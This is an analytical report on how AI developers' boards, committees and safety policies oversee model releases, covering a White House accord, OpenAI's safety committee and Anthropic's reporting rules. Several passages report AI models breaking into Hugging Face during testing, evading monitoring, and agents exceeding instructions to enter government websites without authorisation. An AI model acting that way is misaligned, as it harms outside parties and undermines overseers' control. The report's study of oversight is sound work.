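The Accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies don't have to publish the auditors' reports, so the public may have to take the companies' word that they passed, according to Mondaq.

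Existing law might fill a little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might treat a broken public promise as deception, though a vague promise is hard to prove false. California's SB 53 offers a more direct route, because a developer that wrote its new board committee into the framework it publishes under that law could face a penalty for not following through. It would be a good sign if the six companies did this voluntarily, since doing so has almost no downside for them unless they mean to break the promise.

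### The timetable of December 2026

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI.) The White House statement, quoted by CNA (2026), sets two deadlines for the companies.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety";
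- announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor the alignment of its models.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It presents all of these deadlines as firm. The White House's own wording is weakest on the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, whereas they "committed" to the minimum standards due the same day. The difference may be a slip of drafting.

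The order of the steps is also a little awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards and may at first have nothing agreed to audit against. If a company uses all the time it has, its committee will first review compliance on the day the standards are finished, with no record of how the controls have worked. The committee may therefore have little to review at that meeting. Outsiders would learn more from a second meeting, but no date has been set for one. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that no date has been set for completing an audit either.

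The change in how the auditor's job is described may matter more than the dates. Under the Accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. The December statement has the auditor "monitor model safety", which an audit firm could do by testing a model without looking at how the company decides on releases. Outside evaluators already do a fair amount of this testing. If the companies hire only model testers, directors will learn more about the models but nothing new about whether management passes on bad results.

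The task force is temporary. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work, so its term would end in mid-February 2027. That is about two weeks after the committees' first meetings, hardly enough time for the task force to notice and press a company that has done nothing. The task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

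### The case for the Accord and the case against it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. He has an obvious interest in a voluntary scheme, but its breadth is an advantage. It covers Meta, which turned down the European Code, and Nvidia, which was not among the Code's first signatories.

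Mondaq's commentary argues that detailed technical rules for AI could soon be out of date, whereas a duty to have working controls and let independent people test them should last longer. The people who run the companies signed the Accord, which includes the principle of independent checking, so a safety officer who wants a reporting line to the board can cite it. The Accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the signatories would find it awkward to argue later that a similar law was unworkable.

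Opponents say the companies have been asked to supervise themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A critic could add that such a pledge may reduce pressure on Congress while changing little inside the companies, several of which already had safety teams, outside testers and some form of board oversight.

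Directors can also come under pressure from the government, as happened at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who had signed the Accord for Nvidia, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed its position by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him. The dispute was not about AI model safety. But the Accord relies on independent directors to resist pressure from a chief executive, and in this case the government that sponsors the Accord lobbied a board on a chief executive's behalf.

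The critics seem right about the Accord as it stands. A company could meet every date in the timetable with a team that answers to the head of product, an auditor who tests one model, and a committee that meets once and is made up of the chief executive's friends. The Accord looks more valuable as a draft for a law, since its gaps are well known and other industries have filled most of them.

Congress may take up the oversight of AI companies. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Tougher state rules on governance could therefore remain in force. The bill would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build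 their successors with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. For the audits to strengthen independent oversight, the bill would also have to specify who receives the auditor's findings, because an audit that goes only to the chief executive leaves the directors no better informed.

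## How does OpenAI's board committee oversee safety, and has it stopped anything?

OpenAI formed a board committee for safety two years before it signed the White House Accord. The committee can halt a release, a power the Accord leaves out, but there is no confirmed case of it doing so. In 2026 OpenAI paused training more than once and held back a new model, but management appears to have made those decisions itself.

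### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that made ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

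Helen Toner, one of the three, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman's conduct as a self-deleting message. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to suppress the discussion.

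OpenAI's later board gave a different account of Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm it hired, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety processes have an oversight problem even when no particular product worries them.

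The directors had used a board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the dismissal last. They also had no established way to hear from staff without Altman's knowledge, which is probably why the chief scientist resorted to disappearing messages.

### The committee with the chief executive on it, and without him

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, led it with two other outside directors and Altman, the chief executive. Five technical managers also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems, so six of the first nine members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Directors heard from the managers who ran the tests, but those managers would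 have had to criticise the company in front of Altman. He was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, that summer.

The review led to a different committee, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described in September 2024 as an "independent Board oversight committee". Its four members were Kolter, the chair; the technology executive Adam D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", would have the authority to delay a release.

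That last phrase left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone or needed the board, which included Altman. OpenAI (2025) no longer used the phrase in its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, prepared for a summit in Paris. It said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

OpenAI's September announcement also mentions one release that the committee had reviewed, the model o1. But OpenAI launched a preview of o1 on 12 September, and the board resolution setting out the new committee's authority is dated 15 September. At least part of the review therefore seems to have taken place while Altman was a member.

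### The agreements with California and Delaware

Until October 2025, the committee's powers rested only on the board's own resolution. That month, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have challenged that plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, with the sole right to appoint its directors.

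The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October contains the most detail on the committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company, which puts some distance between it and management. This also creates a legal difficulty, because a committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to another. The memorandum's solution is a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

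The strength of that right depends on whether the contract requires the committee to approve each major release or only lets it object. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. This doesn't settle the question, because under that practice executives briefed the committee, which could delay a release if it had concerns. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it.

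The committee's power to halt a release is clearer. It may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. Without this clause, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had met the thresholds. If the model in the hypothetical pathogen case had refused the required 99 per cent of requests but given expert help with the rest, a committee with this power could still have blocked its release.

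Two other clauses support the committee. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the directors. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An executive therefore could not properly argue for a risky launch on the grounds that a delay would be expensive. The executive could still make the possibly more persuasive argument that falling behind a less careful competitor would harm the mission.

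The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments and calls the committee a "critical decision maker" on safety. Both states get advance notice of changes, and California's notice covers material changes to the committee's authority. This requirement implies that the nonprofit's board can reduce that authority, though California would have a chance to object first. The memorandum is considerably firmer than the White House Accord because disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco and neither side can end it alone.

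The main weakness is that the nonprofit's board and the company's board overlap. The agreements required only Kolter to stay off the company's board from the start. The other three members of the committee sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, and so did Altman. If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit's board would have to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, nearly all of whom also sat on the nonprofit's board. The memorandum deals with this partly by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Outside lawyers provide the training together with the chief compliance officer, who works for the company those directors supervise.

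### From a test result to the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of safety rules, describes how it decides on a release. The rules cover harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and set two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger without precedent. In the version of April 2025, a decision goes through five steps:

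1. Staff test the model's dangerous capabilities and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the protections further or strengthening them.
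4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group is part of management. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without waiting for it. The group belongs to the second line in the three lines model, and the framework does not mention an internal audit unit that would check its work for the directors.

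The gap between the fourth and fifth steps matters most for independence. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but does not require anyone to send the committee the group's recommendation, even when the chief executive has rejected it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The committee can demand much more, but it has to know what to ask for.

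If the invented evaluator worked at OpenAI, her 94 per cent result would go into the Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group might advise against Friday's launch, but Altman could accept the risk and launch anyway. The committee would hear about the disagreement if executives mentioned it in their briefing, if it appeared in board papers, or if an employee told a director. Executives control the first two routes. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by sending each recommendation to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, and by holding any release on which the two disagree until the committee has met.

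OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and under the EU's Code of Practice. The framework gives oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary. The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes to the framework "for oversight". A subsidiary's directors may not be able to stand up to the parent company, so a committee with the power to halt releases worldwide seems a better choice. The legal department manages changes to the framework. The chief compliance officer may propose changes, but the framework does not give that officer a reporting line to the committee.

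### Nobody will say whether it has halted a release

In November 2025, shortly after the agreements, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release. He declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter's refusal is weak evidence either way. A committee might reasonably keep its discussions private so that staff speak openly, and a veto can work without being used, because executives who expect an objection may fix the problem first. But a committee that approves everything would look the same from outside. Without revealing anything about the models, Kolter could have said how many releases the committee had delayed or changed.

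### The break-in at Hugging Face

The committee had more to do after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test. According to Fortune (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

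The power to halt releases is of little use against an accident during testing. But the committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked beforehand which monitoring systems were running on which models. It is not known whether it did. Сизов (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety practices afterwards.

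### GPT-6 Astra and the August pauses

The case of GPT-6 Astra, which took no part in the break-in, bears more directly on the committee. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

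OpenAI presented the slowdown as following its framework, but for a Critical model the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development", not just slow it, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, or that it had already specified the safeguards. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. An independent committee would be well placed to decide whether management had interpreted its own rule too leniently, but it is not known whether the committee considered the question.

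The delay in updating the framework was an earlier failure. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. The committee could have asked for the missing safeguards at any time between those announcements. Directors who see their job mainly as approving or blocking launches may overlook this kind of unfinished work.

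On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin also reports a new monitoring system that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost. The system is compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. This is substantial spending on safety, and there is no sign that directors had to force management into it.

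OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The committee has the final say on such releases, according to the TechCrunch article, so it could have blocked Astra and did not. It had about four weeks from the first warning, which was enough time even for part-time directors to meet, if executives gave them the evidence early. It is not established whether the committee voted or asked for any of the protections.

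### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models and promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The following Monday, 28 September, it announced it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

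A manager explained the delay: Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. It also reports that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the delay, but does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise presents the decision as OpenAI's own.

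This is good evidence that a safety report can change a release at OpenAI, since researchers objected, somebody with authority listened, and the company gave up a launch. It is much weaker evidence about the board committee, which is most needed when management and researchers disagree, because here they seem to have ended up agreeing.

Management also had reasons besides safety to be cautious that week. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over its models' behaviour. Altman had also called for a slowdown. The same executives might decide differently if a competitor had just released a better model and officials in Washington were not paying attention.

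The committee may have done more than anyone has disclosed, such as pressing for the August pauses in private or telling Jain's team that it would not approve GPT-6.1. But the only clear public case of OpenAI's directors acting against management is their 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, which they reversed within a week.

### Part-time members without permanent staff

Critics point out that the committee's members work part time and have no permanent staff. Kolter has a university post, and the other three members named in 2024 also sat on a second board. The committee has to judge tests that specialists spend weeks designing, and in August 2026 the company's assessment of Astra changed overnight. Without their own analysts, the directors probably depend on management for most of what they know, as Toner and her colleagues did.

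The committee has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, according to the 2024 announcement. OpenAI also promised that year to consult outside experts to support the committee's work. The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, models, research and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

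This is firmer than most compliance laws. On paper, the committee's members have access to almost anything in the company. But the clause gives that right to the nonprofit and its board, not to the committee, so Kolter might need the support of directors who also sit on the company's board. An employee lent to the committee for a month would still return to a manager who decides her bonus, much like the evaluator with a secondary reporting line.

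The critics therefore seem right that the committee needs its own staff, even if OpenAI honours every commitment. A few engineers hired and paid by the committee, with the right to run their own tests, would cost very little compared with a monitoring system that takes a fifth more computing power. They could also tell the directors which questions to ask. In August, for example, it would have been useful to ask which of OpenAI's other models were running without monitoring.

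### Paul Christiano's seats and the one-year deadline

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added technical expertise to its Safety and Security Committee by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded an alignment nonprofit. Reports differ on which boards he joined. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* puts him on the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation lists him as a member of its own board and the committee, and as a non-voting observer on the company's board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) mentions only the Foundation's board and the committee, so Axios is probably wrong that he joined the company's board.

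The difference matters because the October 2025 agreements gave OpenAI one year from its restructuring, which took effect on 28 October, to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. A full seat on the company's board would have disqualified Christiano from that role.

The two states worded the requirement differently. Delaware's version requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano met this requirement about seven weeks early. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. Read very strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano would then not count, and an existing member would have had to leave the company's board. The more natural reading is a director in office at the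 deadline, and on that reading OpenAI complied, provided that both men still held these seats on 28 October 2026. The Foundation connected the appointment with the commitments in its announcement but did not claim that it fulfils them.

Executives will probably find Christiano hard to reassure. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, stressing that these estimates were subjective, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He is also part-time. The Foundation said he was still advising the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he would stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerned OpenAI. If the committee's other members have not changed, he and Kolter are two of five, so they would need the vote of at least one director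 who also sits on the company's board to reach a majority and halt a release.

He also asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet apply that standard to the committee he joined. The committee could change this by publishing a line or two with each major release on whether it approved the model, what changes it required, and whether the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive had agreed.

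## How does Anthropic route safety reports to its board and its trust?

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about what happens when an employee reports a breach of its safety rules. The report normally goes to an executive, and the board usually hears about it later. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors but does not handle individual reports.

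Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, 2026), in force since 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Its governance section covers who receives reports, who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and what the company must tell the board and the trust.

### Filing a report

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive who oversees compliance with the RSP. Staff can report a suspected breach to the RSO, anonymously or by name. Anthropic must also let them take reports to at least one other executive who does not report to the RSO. This improves on version 2, whose summary mentions only the RSO as a recipient.

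Anthropic sets out the details in a separate RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, Anthropic wrote it for employees and directors, though research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. It covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote its summary.

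Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. According to one employee, people can file from a private device, attach documents, and report after leaving the company. The system gives them a random password so they can log in later and exchange messages with the investigator, who could otherwise do little with a vague complaint except close it.

Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If only three people have seen a test result, the RSO can probably guess who reported it, so Anthropic also promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation. It will not use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

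### When the directors hear about it

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct any confirmed breach, and keep a record of the report and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the investigation did not confirm. Including these lets directors notice if the company keeps dismissing complaints about the same team.

The board hears sooner only if someone at Anthropic concludes that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The company must then notify the directors promptly, and may also tell the public.

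If the hypothetical evaluator worked at Anthropic, she would first have to show that her 94 per cent result was a breach, because the RSP contains few numerical pass marks. She could cite Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its protections against biological weapons, and she would have a good case if the old safeguards refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the new ones refuse 94 per cent. But the governance section doesn't require Anthropic to suspend Friday's launch while it investigates, and the directors might not read about her report until weeks afterwards.

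She has one faster way to reach a director. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one of its recipients must be a director. Because the RSO approves releases, she could complain about that approval and reach a director on Tuesday. She would have to know the rules well and be willing to accuse the RSO, who is one of the company's founders.

The director who receives her complaint does not have to be independent. According to the same employee, that director was Daniela Amodei in the channel's early days. Amodei is Anthropic's president and now also chairs the board. Anthropic could easily fix this by naming an independent director as the recipient.

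### A co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer

Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Both are among Anthropic's seven co-founders. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Kaplan as the chief science officer, who guides the long-term research agenda and oversees foundation model development. McCandlish, by then chief architect, reported to Daniela Amodei.

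The RSP calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" but does not specify who appoints, pays or can dismiss that person, or who they report to. On these points, it gives the RSO less formal protection than European law gives a data protection officer.

The RSO's duties can also conflict. Besides receiving complaints, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure there are enough resources for safety, interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. The officer may therefore have to investigate a complaint about a release they approved, under a rule they drafted and interpreted.

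Kaplan's other job makes this harder. A data protection officer could not hold a comparable second role under the *X-FAB Dresden* test, and the executive who monitors risk should likewise not run research under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic could comply with the Code by assigning risk monitoring to someone else.

Kaplan also has a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at about 242 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, which would still leave him about $4 billion. A safety delay that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost him about $400 million of that.

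There are good arguments for having a founder in the post. Kaplan understands the models, hears about plans early, and has enough standing to refuse a launch. If the chief executive wanted someone more agreeable, Kaplan would be much harder to replace than a hired compliance officer. A co-founder may be a good person to stop a release he considers dangerous, but he is a poor choice to judge a complaint that he was wrong to allow one.

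### Who approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

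They do not have to share the report with the board and the trust until they have approved it, and they must then include their decisions and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is a strength because Anthropic's directors should see objections from the company's own experts, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee. But the directors may see these objections too late, because they normally receive the report for information and do not have to approve it.

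The exception is a decision that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given what other companies' models can already do. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report for such a decision. This requirement makes sense because a company under competitive pressure could use the argument to justify almost anything. But the RSP does not specify who judges whether a decision relies on the argument heavily enough to need both approvals. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they can avoid the extra approvals by giving a different main reason.

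| Matter | Who decides | What the board and the trust do |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a breach | The company investigates | The board gets a quarterly update |
| Confirmed breach with a material safety risk | The company corrects it | The board gets prompt notice |
| Complaint about the RSO | Not specified | At least one director receives it |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Both receive it after approval |
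| Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Board and trust must approve | Each can refuse |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic selects | The board advises, the trust must approve |
| Change to the RSP | Board | The trust gives its view |

The trust gained its powers over outside review in April 2026, with version 3.2. It can require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue should not depend entirely on AI companies. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

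Unless the trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The trust's power to request a review at any other time is valuable because it lets trustees who doubt management's account get a second opinion from someone they have approved. The review does not put anything on hold, so it can take place after a release.

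About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewers could find, for example, that the board did not receive a quarterly update, but they do not examine whether the company judged a risk correctly.

Employees are another check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a version with few omissions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. With 200 readers, it is still difficult to leave out an embarrassing result without anyone noticing.

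### From version 2 to version 3

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the company's commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

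Two conditional promises to delay remain, both for models that reach the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

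Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors may be correct, but the change leaves employees with fewer firm commitments whose breach they can report, even though reports now go to more recipients. Under version 2, an employee could have reported the company for releasing a model without the required safeguards. Under version 3, the same release may not be a breach if management has explained its reasons in a Risk Report.

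The procedure for changing the RSP also favours management. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no vote. Trustees who thought the February rewrite was a mistake could have said so, but they could have blocked it only by putting different directors on the board.

An earlier dispute involved the same weakness. Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without having fully defined level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for level 4, though Obsolete noted that the detailed warning signs were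 missing. The company's changelog dates the end of the promise to March 2025, about two months before the release, so an employee who complained in May would have been citing a rule that no longer existed.

### How the directors are elected

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale on 26 October, describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to profits, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

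The Tech Portal puts that majority at four of seven directors, but the trust does not have a free choice of all four. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes three groups of seats:

- The trust alone elects three directors.
- Other shareholders elect three, and the co-founders control these elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

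The founders' control comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Founder LLC holds the share, and a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote it, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. But the co-founder who serves as RSO helps to choose three of the directors who supervise him.

The seventh seat matters because the trust's three directors need one more vote for a majority. HeadTopics reports that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. If so, they could block the replacement of a seventh director who usually sided with management.

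Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's voting power. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over the board.

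The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus describes no more direct route. This process is slow, but it keeps trustees out of daily management. It also lets them act before relations break down completely, since replacing one director is less drastic than removing a chief executive.

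### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two directors, according to KSL. Vas Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell was a White House official in Trump's first term. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee is a natural candidate for the independent board committee that the White House Accord requires.

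Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant because drug companies regularly have to hold back a product until they have evidence of its safety. But he runs one of the world's largest drug companies, which must limit the time he has to read test results. The committee also has only two members, so it cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote.

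The committee's powers look modest. According to Sharma's (2026) summary of the filing in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the committee "helps oversee model safety and security". Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, identified the chief executive and the RSO as the people who could stop a launch, with the board and the trust joining them when marginal risk is important. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has an explicit power to halt a release.

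The RSP gives the safety and risk committee no role. Breach reports and Risk Reports go to the full board, which Daniela Amodei chairs and which includes Dario Amodei. If directors discuss a complaint about a launch at an ordinary board meeting, the two most senior executives may be present. Sending every report to the committee first would take almost no extra work and would let independent directors ask questions before management had presented its own account.

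### Lapses and accidents

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules by completing one set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. The second was probably more serious in principle, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic found the lapses when it reviewed its own compliance, which is evidence that it looks for mistakes and sometimes publishes them, but not that an employee's complaint can get past an unwilling executive.

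In 2026, Anthropic's management publicly reported four intrusions by Claude models, which are a harder case for this reporting system. The RSP covers catastrophic risk, so such intrusions may not breach it. An employee worried about how the company ran its tests might then have had nothing to report under the noncompliance policy.

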